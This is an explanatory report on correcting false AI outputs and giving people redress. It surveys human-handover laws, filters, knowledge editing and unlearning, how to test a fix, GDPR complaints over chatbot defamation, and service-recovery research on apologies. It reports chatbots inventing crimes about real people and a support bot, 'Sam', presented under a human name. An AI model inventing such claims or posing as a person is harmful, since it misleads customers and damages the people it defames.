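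Several of the law's provisions affect how companies measure support. A phone call counts as answered only if the customer can explain the problem and ask for a person. Companies may not send satisfaction surveys until they have resolved the matter. Most must also publish a yearly evaluation of their service and have an accredited auditor check the measurements. These rules would prevent some misleading statistics, although the law does not require a company to report how many problems its bot solved.

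The law could apply directly to some AI companies, since it appears to cover paid chatbot subscriptions sold mainly to consumers in Spain by companies above the size thresholds. It probably does not cover free accounts, because it applies to services that people receive in exchange for payment or something else of value. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The rules for banks also ban purely automated telephone and electronic support, but they do not allow formal complaints by telephone.

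The law came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, according to El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026). The general deadline is therefore 28 December 2026, and there is no record of results yet.

The European Union has a narrower rule, Directive 2023/2673, for financial contracts that consumers make online or by telephone. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), a customer dealing with a chatbot or automated adviser should always be able to get help from a person before signing, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases", such as renewing a contract or having major difficulties, and without undue burden for the company. A customer whose chatbot gave a false answer about an existing loan might qualify, but would have to argue that the case was justified.

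Member states had until 19 December 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance*. Ireland adopted its version in 2026, and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2026) summarises the right there as covering consumers buying a financial product. Outside finance, a European Commission review found that EU consumers had no general right to reach a person when dealing with a company's chatbot, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

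California has gone furthest in the United States in requiring businesses to connect customers to a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 businesses must try to do so within 15 minutes or call customers back. They can instead offer an appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The law probably began as Assembly Bill 1609. MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026) described that bill in July as covering callers to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the final law kept that threshold, customers of smaller companies will not benefit.

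A Texas proposal, House Bill 914, would require businesses to tell customers when they are interacting with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. Disclosure would have helped the people who wrote to "Sam", but it does not get anyone out of a loop of automated replies.

| Rule | When a person must be available | Status in early December 2026 |
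|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | On request; 95% within three minutes on average | In force; companies must comply by 28 December 2026 |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Before a financial contract; afterwards in justified cases | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| California | Within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas, House Bill 914 | No right to a person; disclosure of AI only | Proposed |

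Under these rules, companies can still use bots for routine questions and outside business hours. The main cost is staff, and a three-minute target could be expensive to meet when many customers call at once, for example after a storm grounds flights. California's option of an appointment is easier to provide and may be enough for a billing dispute, but not for someone stranded at an airport.

### What a handover must include

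Moffatt reached a representative who admitted the chatbot's mistake, but the airline still refused the refund, so a right to speak to a person would have helped him little.

The person who takes over from a bot needs authority to put things right. A company could let frontline staff refund losses up to a fixed sum when the transcript shows that its bot caused them, and require staff to send larger claims to a named team by a set date. Spain's law requires customer service to let people obtain refunds and compensation they are legally owed, but it does not specify that the employee on the line must be able to grant them. In simple cases, a bot authorized to pay refunds or compensation could help the customer more than an employee who lacks that authority.

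The employee also needs the full conversation and the documents the bot used. Otherwise the customer has to start again, and the employee may not realise that the company caused the problem. The employee should check the bot's answer against an independent source, such as the contract or the team that wrote the policy. If they ask the same AI system instead, they may repeat the false answer to the customer.

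The complaint should date from the customer's first message to the bot, so that time spent stuck in a loop counts towards the company's deadline. The customer should receive a reference number before the transfer, in case the connection fails. People without an account, such as the person with the disputed debt, need a way to complain without logging in.

Companies should count a handover as complete only when an employee has taken the case. In the invented example, 300 contacts went to staff. If 60 of those customers hung up while waiting, a report of 300 handovers would include another 60 people who got no help.

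## Correcting a false output and keeping it from returning

Once an employee agrees that an AI system gave a false answer, the company can often give the person who complained the right one within minutes. Stopping the system from repeating the falsehood to other people is much harder, especially if it is a language model. *Recurrence* is the return of a false output after the company has heard about it or tried to fix it.

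### Why a model has no entry to correct

A database keeps each fact in a known place, so a bank employee can correct a customer's old address by changing one field, and later letters go to the new address. A language model has no such field. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, and each of them can contribute to many different answers. The model computes every answer from the weights and the wording of the question, so a falsehood may appear for one wording but not another.

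Searching the training data doesn't solve the problem. In 2023, someone who wanted to know what personal data OpenAI had used complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to Ireland. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said it had no index for finding a particular person's data. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. It found no trace of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training.

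Even a perfect index might contain nothing to delete. Jansen and Meyerdierks write in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that AI systems that invent facts about people are producing new content, not repeating errors in their training data. In one case, described in a complaint by the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never been charged with a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

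### Correcting the decision or the source

When an AI system has made a wrong decision about someone, staff can change the decision without changing the system. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could withdraw a false fraud finding, cancel the debt and return the money without changing MiDAS. This is the fastest correction and it damages nothing else, but the system may make the same mistake about the next person, or about the same person the next time it runs. Other organisations that received the decision, such as a tax office, will also keep acting on it until the agency tells them it was wrong.

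If a chatbot took a false answer from one of the deployer's documents, the deployer can correct the document, and the change takes effect as soon as the search index updates. The correction can improve answers in every language, and it remains in place when the developer replaces the model.

ChatGPT stopped producing the false story about Holmen after an update. According to an article republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb attributes the change to the chatbot now searching the web when people ask about a person. Holmen and noyb still worried that the model itself retained false information about him. If so, it could resurface whenever ChatGPT answered without searching.

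A deployer can edit its own policy pages but not most of the web. Even when the source is correct, a chatbot can get the answer wrong, as when Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. The deployer can then add the rule to the chatbot's standing instructions. This takes minutes, but a long list of such patches becomes hard to maintain, and the model may not follow all of them.

### Blocking a name or a claim

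In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write several names. 404 Media reported that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and noted that many of the six had complained of defamation by ChatGPT.

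The cause was a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user saw it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. This is probably why spelling the name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not work, since the reply would still have contained the name.

OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out ChatGPT's false bribery claim about Hood, the Australian mayor, according to TechSpot. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* recounts that ChatGPT was already failing on his name about a month after he threatened to sue in 2023. The block lasted more than a year and a half.

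Blocking names also prevented accurate and harmless uses of them. ChatGPT could no longer say that Hood was the whistleblower in the case, or help other people called Brian Hood with a letter or a CV. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not have used it to write a class list. ZME Science reported that OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" in less than a day, but that the other names still stopped the chatbot.

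Willison pointed out that the filter covered only the consumer ChatGPT apps and not the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Those companies' chatbots could therefore have kept repeating the claim about Hood. A name filter can also miss an answer that identifies someone by job title or gives the name in another alphabet.

A company could block the false claim without blocking Hood's name. Whenever a draft answer mentions him, a second model could check whether it accuses him of taking part in the bribery and, if so, replace the accusation with the correct account. This would catch most paraphrases and translations. It would add some cost and delay to each answer it checked, and it would sometimes make mistakes, such as blocking a news summary that describes how ChatGPT defamed him. Because the filter is separate from the model, it can keep working after the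 model is replaced, provided the company installs it in every product.

### Changing the model

Developers can also try to change what the model itself produces, and one approach is *knowledge editing*. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit as replacing the object. For Hood, the subject would be his name, the relation his role in the bribery case, and the edit would replace "offender" with "whistleblower". The paper evaluates edits by whether the model gives the new fact (*reliability*), whether it still gives it when the question is reworded (*generality*), and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same (*locality*).

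Several editing methods, including one called MEMIT, treat some of the model's layers as a kind of lookup table. The subject produces a list of numbers, the key k\*, and multiplying the key by a grid of weights W gives a second list, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. The editor works out which list, v\*, would lead the model to the new fact. It then looks for a new grid W′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

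‖W′k\* − v\*‖² + λ Σ ‖W′kᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

The first part measures how far the model still is from the new fact. The second measures how much the edit changes what the model retrieves for other keys kᵢ, and λ sets how heavily that damage counts. Keys for related subjects overlap, so an edit strong enough to change one fact usually shifts others a little.

The calculation can take minutes or less on a small model, but the result is often fragile. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits about well-known subjects with RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether a change carries through to related facts and other names for the subject. After edits with a version of MEMIT, the model often did not produce the new fact even when asked for it directly, so the scores for related facts rest on between 18 and 99 edits, depending on the condition. The paper links these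 failures to names that span several *tokens*, the fragments of text that models process. Most people's full names also span several tokens. However, the paper focuses on models that fill in masked words, and the failures may be less common in most chatbots, which write from left to right.

Edits also interfere with each other, and correcting a whole biography that a model has invented takes many edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies repeated edits to the same subject. On a Llama model, its method, RoSE, outperformed the alternatives for up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% at 40 edits. On a Qwen model, it still led after 40 edits, with 64.9%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) covers about 5,000 accumulated edits. Its method replays earlier edits so the model retains them, and it reduces the damage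 to the model's general abilities. This is progress, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could receive more than 5,000 justified complaints.

*Unlearning* is meant to make a model stop producing certain material. Engineers typically train the model to give that material a lower probability, while training it on other text to preserve its remaining abilities. With too little training, the model can still produce the material when a question is reworded, but too much damages its knowledge of related subjects. Later training can also bring suppressed material back. The technique suits memorised passages. An invented story has no original passage, so engineers would have to collect examples of the false answers and train the model to say something else, such as that it has no reliable information about the person.

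Retraining from scratch is the most thorough fix, but it can take months and is far too expensive for a single complaint, so in practice a developer would save corrections for its next model. Removing false documents from the training data should help when those documents caused the error. Removing everything about a person could make matters worse, because models are especially likely to invent answers about facts that rarely appear in their training data. If OpenAI filters out someone's details, it should also train the model to decline questions about people who rarely appear in that data.

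The times below are rough estimates and do not include testing.

| Fix | Time | What it can miss | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the decision or record | Minutes to days | Future decisions; copies held elsewhere | Nothing in the system |
| Correct the retrieved source | Minutes to days | Answers given without searching; answers that contradict the source | Little |
| Block a name | Hours | Descriptions without the name; other products | All true answers about the person and their namesakes |
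| Block a claim | Hours to days | Unusual phrasings; other products | Some true answers that mention the claim |
| Edit the model | Minutes to days | Paraphrases, other languages, related facts, later models | Nearby facts; general ability after many edits |
| Unlearn | Hours to weeks | Reworded questions; return after later training | Neighbouring knowledge |
| Retrain | Months | Inventions with no source in the data | Possibly true knowledge about the person |

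A developer can combine these measures. It could block the claim on the day it confirms the error, correct any faulty source, and use the complaint as a training example for the next model. The claim filter should stay in place until tests show that the new model does not repeat the error without it.

### Testing a correction

To find out whether a fix worked, a company can ask the system about the subject many times and count the repeats. If there are none, the falsehood may be gone, or it may just be rare. Suppose it appears in a share p of answers. The chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

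(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean answers, the falsehood could still appear in 1% of answers, so 100,000 similar queries could produce up to 1,000 repeats. Lowering that limit to 10 would take 30,000 clean answers. At one cent per answer, that test would cost $300.

The number of samples the test needs depends on how often people ask the question. If 20 people a year ask about a private person, an error rate of 1% means one repeat every five years, and 300 samples may be enough. Testing answers about a celebrity or an airline's refund policy takes more samples because many more people ask about them.

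The company should also run the same test before the fix, because otherwise it could mistake luck for a successful correction and announce it. If a falsehood originally appeared in one answer out of 200, a test of 300 samples would miss it about 22% of the time even if the company had changed nothing.

The formula also assumes that the test questions resemble those that people ask. Asking "Who is Brian Hood?" 300 times tests only that question. A better test would vary the wording, include indirect questions such as "Which Australian mayors have been involved in bribery cases?", and cover other languages, with web search on and off. Even then, the overall bound may not hold for every kind of question. If only 6 of the 300 questions are in Norwegian and all 6 answers are clean, the rate in Norwegian could still be as high as 39%.

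Someone also has to decide whether each answer repeats the falsehood. Searching for the original sentence would miss paraphrases, so a company would probably use another AI model to judge the answers and have people check a sample of its decisions. If that model misses a fifth of the repeats, the upper bound on the repeat rate after 300 answers with no detected repeats rises from 1% to 1.25%.

A clean test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. After an AI Overview in Google's search results falsely tied a performer named MacIsaac to criminal offences, a Google spokesperson called the summaries "dynamic and frequently changing", Search Engine Journal reported. That summary no longer appears, but it could come back if it disappeared only because the summaries change and not because Google fixed something. The company should therefore repeat the test whenever it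 changes the model, the search system or the instructions.

### Keene v. Google

A dispute over recurrence can go on for a long time. James Keene, an author whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says he is a former FBI operative. He is suing Google in Chicago for defamation over AI Overviews about him. In November 2025, the parties told the court that a trial would take about a week if the case survived Google's motion to dismiss, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025). A judge let part of the case go ahead in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the new allegations, which Keene has not yet proved.

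Keene alleges that in late May 2025 Google, citing Wikipedia, stated that he was serving life without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to Keene, the Wikipedia article did not say this. He says he complained on May 27 and May 31 and again after June 27, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error" by its AI. On June 15, 2026, an Overview allegedly stated again that he was serving life without parole, this time naming a town in North Carolina. Keene says other Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September.

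If the allegations are true, the claim about a life sentence is a clear recurrence. The statements about guns and drugs are different claims, so a filter or edit aimed at the murder story would not have stopped them. They are also harder to correct. In another disputed Overview, Google allegedly stated that Keene received ten years in prison for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene denies ever facing a weapons charge, so a fix would have to remove the reference to weapons and keep any part of the statement that is accurate.

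If Keene is right about the Wikipedia article, correcting the source was not an option. *Black Bird* is about an informant and another prisoner, so Google's system may have merged two men who appear on the same pages. A fix for that kind of error should make the system distinguish between the two men, and a test of the fix should include questions about both.

Repeated notice matters legally because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He argues that Google's failure to take reasonable steps to correct them for seventeen months shows this. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October. Screenshots can show that an Overview appeared but not how often. Google's records would be better evidence because they could show what it changed after May 2025, whether it tested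 the change, and how many people saw the false statements afterwards. In a Munich case against Google, a similar statement returned eight days after notice.

### The right to rectification

Article 16 of the EU's GDPR lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Article 5 requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct such data. People don't have to be customers to have these rights, so the law covers non-users like Hood and Holmen, at least if they live in a country where it applies.

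Whether an invented statement is personal data is not settled. Jansen and Meyerdierks argue that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, a confident error should usually qualify, because the system presents it as fact.

noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that could clarify what the law requires. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, over inaccurate data in ChatGPT's answers and the difficulty of finding out what data OpenAI had processed. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI then replied to the person concerned, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. By January 2025, the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after the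 filing.

The other complaint is Holmen's. When he contacted OpenAI about the murder story, he got a template answer. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him, and suggested a fine. The Irish authority had taken the lead by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026. By comparison, ChatGPT was blocking Hood's name about a month after he threatened to sue.

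Italy's data protection authority, the only one in Europe to have reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine concerned matters such as the legal basis for training and a data breach, so it would not have settled how to correct a false answer. Regulators have had more success with informal pressure. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training.

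In 2024, OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every inaccuracy because of the "technical complexity of how our models work", and suggested that people ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output entirely, according to another article at the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. AI News reported that OpenAI also described factual accuracy as "an area of active research". Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), people can request correction or removal, but OpenAI considers these requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

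noyb replied that people have a right to correction as well as a right to deletion, and that the company cannot choose between them. The difference matters to someone like Hood, who would presumably prefer that ChatGPT call him a whistleblower than that it refuse to mention him. noyb also argues that a system that cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. Taken literally, this would stop every current chatbot from answering questions about people, including the many it answers correctly.

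A developer can stop nearly all repeats of a known false claim without repairing every weight in the model. It can filter the claim, give the model a reliable source and test the result. OpenAI is probably right that it cannot guarantee a falsehood will never return, but the law requires reasonable steps, so a regulator could require a company to take these measures and report how often the claim still appears in tests. The regulator should not accept the lack of a guarantee as a reason to do nothing.

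### Telling people who relied on the error

A correction usually helps only people who ask later. Those who have already seen the false answer may still believe it or be about to lose money because of it. After Moffatt's complaint, Air Canada could have searched its chatbot's logs for other passengers who had received the same wrong rule. Some may have bought full-price tickets and never learned that the chatbot had misled them.

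Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In its complaint for Holmen, noyb asks in a heading for notice to "all the recipients of the output", but in the text beneath it asks only for a temporary limit on processing his data. If the Irish authority treats ChatGPT users as recipients, OpenAI may have to contact them.

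It is technically possible to reach many of the users who saw a false answer. OpenAI stores conversations until people delete them, and normally removes deleted ones within 30 days. It could search the stored conversations automatically for a name and a false claim, then attach a correction to the old answer. Holmen's original conversation was still available after ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story, so anyone who opened it would have read the accusation with no warning. Reaching people who saw an AI Overview without signing in to Google is much harder. Google could instead show a correction for some months when people search for the harmed person's name, if that person agrees.

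The person's agreement matters because a notice can spread the falsehood again. A message that repeated the word "murder" would not help someone who had forgotten the answer about Holmen. A notice about a person could state only that an earlier answer about them was false and that the reader should disregard it. When the error concerns a refund, a debt or a medicine, the notice has to be specific enough for people to act on. It should give the wrong statement, the right one, any deadline that still applies and a way to claim for a loss.

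Searching private conversations for an error also intrudes on users' privacy, and people who often get notices about small mistakes would learn to ignore them. A company could send notices only for errors that may cause serious harm or financial loss, and use software to find the affected conversations without showing them to staff. It should start the search before the logs expire. A passenger who learns the correct fare rule before buying a ticket doesn't need compensation.

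## What service-recovery studies show about apology, explanation and payment

A company that has corrected a false answer still has to decide what else to offer the people it harmed. Marketing researchers have studied a similar question since the early 1980s, mostly in hotels, restaurants, shops and other services. They use the term *service recovery* for what a firm does to put things right with a customer after a failure. Most of their studies predate today's chatbots, but they show how people respond to apologies, explanations and money.

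### Three kinds of fairness

Tax, Brown and Chandrashekaran (1998) showed in *Customer Evaluations of Service Complaint Experiences* that customers judge a firm's response to a complaint by the outcome (distributive justice), the procedure that led to it (procedural justice) and how staff treated them (interactional justice). A fair outcome might be a refund or a replacement. A fair procedure is easy to use, quick and flexible. Fair treatment means that staff are polite, honest and willing to make an effort. Most of the complainants in the study were dissatisfied with how firms had handled their recent complaints.

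*A Model of Customer Satisfaction with Service Encounters Involving Failure and Recovery* (Smith, Bolton and Wagner, 1998) examines four things a firm can control: how much it pays, how fast it responds, whether it apologises, and whether it acts before the customer complains.

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows why the three kinds of fairness should be judged separately. The representative who admitted the chatbot's mistake treated Moffatt reasonably, but the procedure was slow and the airline still refused the refund.

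### What two meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) covers 87 studies with 28,826 participants. *A meta-analysis of satisfaction with complaint handling in services* (Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis, 2009) covers 60 samples from 50 papers.

Both teams estimated how strongly each kind of fairness predicts satisfaction. A coefficient of 0.5 means that customers who score one standard deviation higher on one kind of fairness are half a standard deviation more satisfied, with the other two kinds held constant.

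| Kind of fairness | Satisfaction with how the firm handled the complaint (Orsingher and colleagues) | The same (Gelbrich and Roschk) | Overall satisfaction with the firm (Gelbrich and Roschk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.25 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Procedure | 0.09 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.19 |

The outcome clearly matters most for satisfaction with the complaint itself. For overall satisfaction with the firm, treatment matters about as much as the outcome, since the gap between 0.41 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The teams disagree about statistical significance partly because Orsingher and colleagues used a sample size of 3,214 in their tests, while Gelbrich and Roschk used a more cautious 241.

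Procedure has the lowest scores. Gelbrich and Roschk suggest this may be because customers see little of what happens inside a firm. Procedure still matters, because if a support bot closes a complaint before anyone reads it, there will be no outcome to judge.

The type of loss also changes what people care about. When a failure had cost customers money, Gelbrich and Roschk found a coefficient of 0.58 for the outcome and zero for treatment. When it had not, the coefficient for the outcome was lower, at 0.37, and the one for treatment was higher, at 0.25. These figures come from only seven and six samples, but they suggest that courtesy does little for someone like Moffatt. It may mean more to someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who got only a template answer from OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely called him a murderer.

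Most of this evidence consists of people's ratings, and someone who has just received a refund may rate everything else more kindly. In Gelbrich and Roschk's data, scores for outcome and treatment correlated at 0.61, and compensation made staff behaviour seem fairer. Their "compensation" includes apologies, on the grounds that an apology restores some of the customer's lost esteem. They count an explanation of what went wrong as part of staff behaviour, along with listening and showing regret, so their results don't isolate the effect of an explanation.

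*Customers' emotions in service failure and recovery* (Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova, 2020) compared recovery measures across studies and found that, of these, only money reduced customers' negative emotions. Clear information about the waiting time and the steps involved could strengthen positive ones. A company can provide that information on the day the complaint arrives, even if it needs weeks to investigate.

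Larger payments bring diminishing returns. In *Do Complainants Appreciate Overcompensation?*, Gelbrich and Roschk (2011) found across 17 experiments that refunding more than the purchase price adds much less to customers' satisfaction after a complaint than a refund up to that price. In *How much is enough?*, Kenesei and Kolos (2026) say the evidence on compensation is still inconsistent and warn that paying too much can hinder recovery, as paying too little does.

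### Apologies and coupons at Uber

Ratings of fairness do not show what customers will do. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) followed 1.5 million Uber riders in the United States after a late trip in 2017. They counted a trip as late if it was among roughly the latest 5% in its city, which usually meant it arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes after the app's first estimate.

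An hour after the trip, Uber sent most of these riders an email. Some got an apology, some a $5 coupon and some both, while a control group got nothing. In one version of the apology, Uber only expressed regret for the delay. In another it admitted that the estimate was its fault, and in a third it promised to work on giving arrival times that riders could count on. The researchers then tracked all the riders for 84 days.

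| Email | Average trips in the next seven days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.848 |
| Apology | 2.851 |
| $5 coupon | 2.877 |
| Apology and $5 coupon | 2.879 |

The coupon increased trips by about 1%, and adding an apology made almost no difference. After subtracting discounts and adjusting for riders' past use of Uber, the researchers found that the coupon alone raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, while none of the apologies alone had a significant effect. By day 84, riders who had received only an apology were spending about 1% less than those who had received nothing.

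The adjusted result is more reliable than the raw spending figures because Uber's system had distributed new riders slightly unevenly among the groups. The raw figures make the plain apology look better, at $45.86 in the first week against $45.42 for the control group.

All these effects are small. In a separate analysis, Halperin and colleagues found that riders with the most delayed trips later spent 5–10% less than similar riders who arrived on time, so a coupon probably won back only part of what Uber had lost. But only about 30% of recipients opened the emails, and the effect on people who read them may have been larger. Three of the researchers had worked at Uber, although their contract meant that nobody could review the manuscript before release.

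The timing of the coupon also seems to matter. Riders spent more after a coupon that followed a late trip than after one that Uber sent at a random time. The comparison is rough because riders could use the random coupon several times within a week, and each use lowered their spending net of discounts. But Halperin and colleagues describe an experiment at Via, another ride company, where a $5 credit increased spending after a bad ride but not at a random time. An apology alone had no significant effect at Via either.

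### Apologies and cash on eBay

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the Uber results. In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a large seller on the German eBay site. Between November 2007 and April 2008, 632 customers gave the firm a neutral or negative rating. The firm wrote to ask each of them to withdraw the rating, which eBay allowed at the time if both sides agreed. It apologized to some customers and offered the others €2.50 or €5 to do so. The average purchase was €23.20.

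Of those who received an apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. Offers of money worked less well for expensive purchases, while the apology worked about equally well at any price.

The emails differed in more than the apology. The sample apology explained why the goods were late, blamed the manufacturer and spoke of resolving the problem together. The offer of money contained no apology or explanation and asked for the customer's bank details. The explanation or the friendlier tone may therefore account for part of the apology's success. The experiment also did not include customers whom the firm only asked to withdraw the rating, so it cannot show whether the offer of money helped at all.

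Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict with their own results. Customers can withdraw a rating at almost no expense but have to pay for another Uber ride. Uber's coupon was also a gift, while the eBay seller offered money as part of a bargain, which customers may have seen as a bribe. A company that makes a refund conditional on deleting a critical post could provoke the same reaction.

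The main problem with applying Abeler and colleagues' study to redress is that they measured whether customers withdrew their ratings. A withdrawal improved the seller's reputation, but the customer was no better off and later buyers lost a warning. eBay has since abolished such withdrawals. A polite email from an AI company could similarly persuade someone to take down a post about a dangerous medical answer before the company has fixed the fault.

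In a laboratory experiment described in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) found that people who had harmed others apologised mainly when they feared punishment and when their intentions were hard to judge. If it was unclear whether the harm was deliberate, victims were less likely to punish those who apologised. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company was careless with its chatbot or unlucky, so an apology may protect the company from criticism it deserves.

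### Why a second failure does more damage

Uber also tested repeated apologies. When riders had a second or third late trip, the researchers randomly chose which of them would get another email. A second apology with a coupon worked no better than sending no email. After a third late trip, riders who got a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had received only two.

Halperin and colleagues explain this with a model in which customers cannot directly see whether a firm is reliable. Customers take an apology as a sign that the failure was unusual, so they expect better next time. If the firm fails again, it has also broken an implied promise. The results for the email that made an explicit promise fit this explanation, because its benefit had disappeared by the end of the study, even with a coupon.

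An invented example shows how quickly trust can fall. Suppose 80% of companies are careful and give a customer a wrong answer 5% of the time, while the other 20% are careless and do so 25% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that the customer is dealing with a careful company is

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 44%

After a second wrong answer, the chance that the company is careful falls to 14%. Now suppose the customer complained after the first wrong answer, and that a careful company would have used the complaint to reduce its error rate to 1%, while a careless one would have changed nothing. A second error then lowers the chance to 3%. A repeated error is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness when it follows a complaint.

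If James Keene's allegations against Google are true, the company's private apology probably made it worse when the AI's false claim about a life sentence later returned. A company should not tell someone it has fixed a false statement until it has tested the fix. It can more safely describe what it has done, such as blocking the claim, and say when it will check again.

### The service recovery paradox

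Some managers and researchers believe that a well-handled failure can leave customers happier than if nothing had gone wrong, an idea called the *service recovery paradox*. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) tested this by combining studies that compared customers after an excellent recovery with customers who had experienced no failure.

| Measure | Combined correlation | Samples |
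|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.125 | 18 |
| Intention to buy again | −0.072 | 12 |
| Recommending the firm | −0.080 | 6 |
| Image of the firm | −0.084 | 2 |

A positive number supports the paradox, and only the number for satisfaction is positive. That effect is modest. If the two groups were equally large and their scores followed a bell curve, about 60% of the customers with an excellent recovery would be more satisfied than the average customer with no failure, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The results for recommendations and image are compatible with no effect. De Matos and colleagues also treat the result for buying again as non-significant, although its confidence interval, from −0.143 to −0.002, lies just below zero.

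Even the effect on satisfaction may depend on the industry. It was large in four hotel studies (0.495), close to zero in restaurants (0.044) and slightly negative in other services (−0.057). A hotel can move a guest to a better room on the spot, which may help explain the difference. De Matos and colleagues left out one study of about 48,000 people because it would have dominated the result. It had more than six times as many people as the 18 samples combined.

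The paradox should be least likely where redress matters most. Drawing on earlier research, de Matos and colleagues expect it mainly when the failure is mild and the customer's first with the firm, its cause seems temporary, and the firm had little control over it. In their example, an apology might satisfy a guest delayed at a hotel desk, but probably not one who missed a flight because of the delay.

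Serious AI errors meet few of these conditions. A false fraud finding is not mild, and people may reasonably expect software to make the same mistake again. Companies would do better to prevent these errors than to hope to benefit from handling them well.

### Apologies from a chatbot, and who gets the blame

Neither the Uber nor the eBay experiment compared an apology from a chatbot with one from a person, but the two might differ. Abeler and colleagues thought customers might have responded as if the seller's email came from someone who felt ashamed, when it came from an employee whose job was to send such emails. If that is why the apology worked, it should work less well when customers know that a bot wrote it. But the researchers also suggested that an apology may trigger a habit of forgiving that people find hard to resist, in which case a bot's apology could work just as well.

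In the model used by Halperin and colleagues, customers can learn something about a firm from its apology only if reliable firms are more willing to apologise than unreliable ones, which usually requires the firm to give something up. This is a reason for scepticism about apologies from a chatbot, which can make millions a day for almost nothing. A refund costs the firm the same whether a bot or an employee announces it, so a bot that can issue refunds may do more for a customer than an employee who can only apologise.

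Companies could test this by sending customers the same apology and refund, signed by a bot for some and by an employee for others. They should not give the bot a human name, as Cursor did with its support bot "Sam", to make its apology seem more sincere. Honesty is part of fair treatment, and customers who discover the pretence have a second reason to complain.

De Matos and colleagues cite research showing that customers forgive a firm more readily when they think it had little control over what went wrong. This gives a deployer a reason to blame the developer of its AI model, much as the eBay seller blamed the manufacturer and wrote that the seller had no direct influence on the delivery time. That excuse would often mislead customers, because the deployer chose the system, wrote its instructions and decided which answers employees would check.

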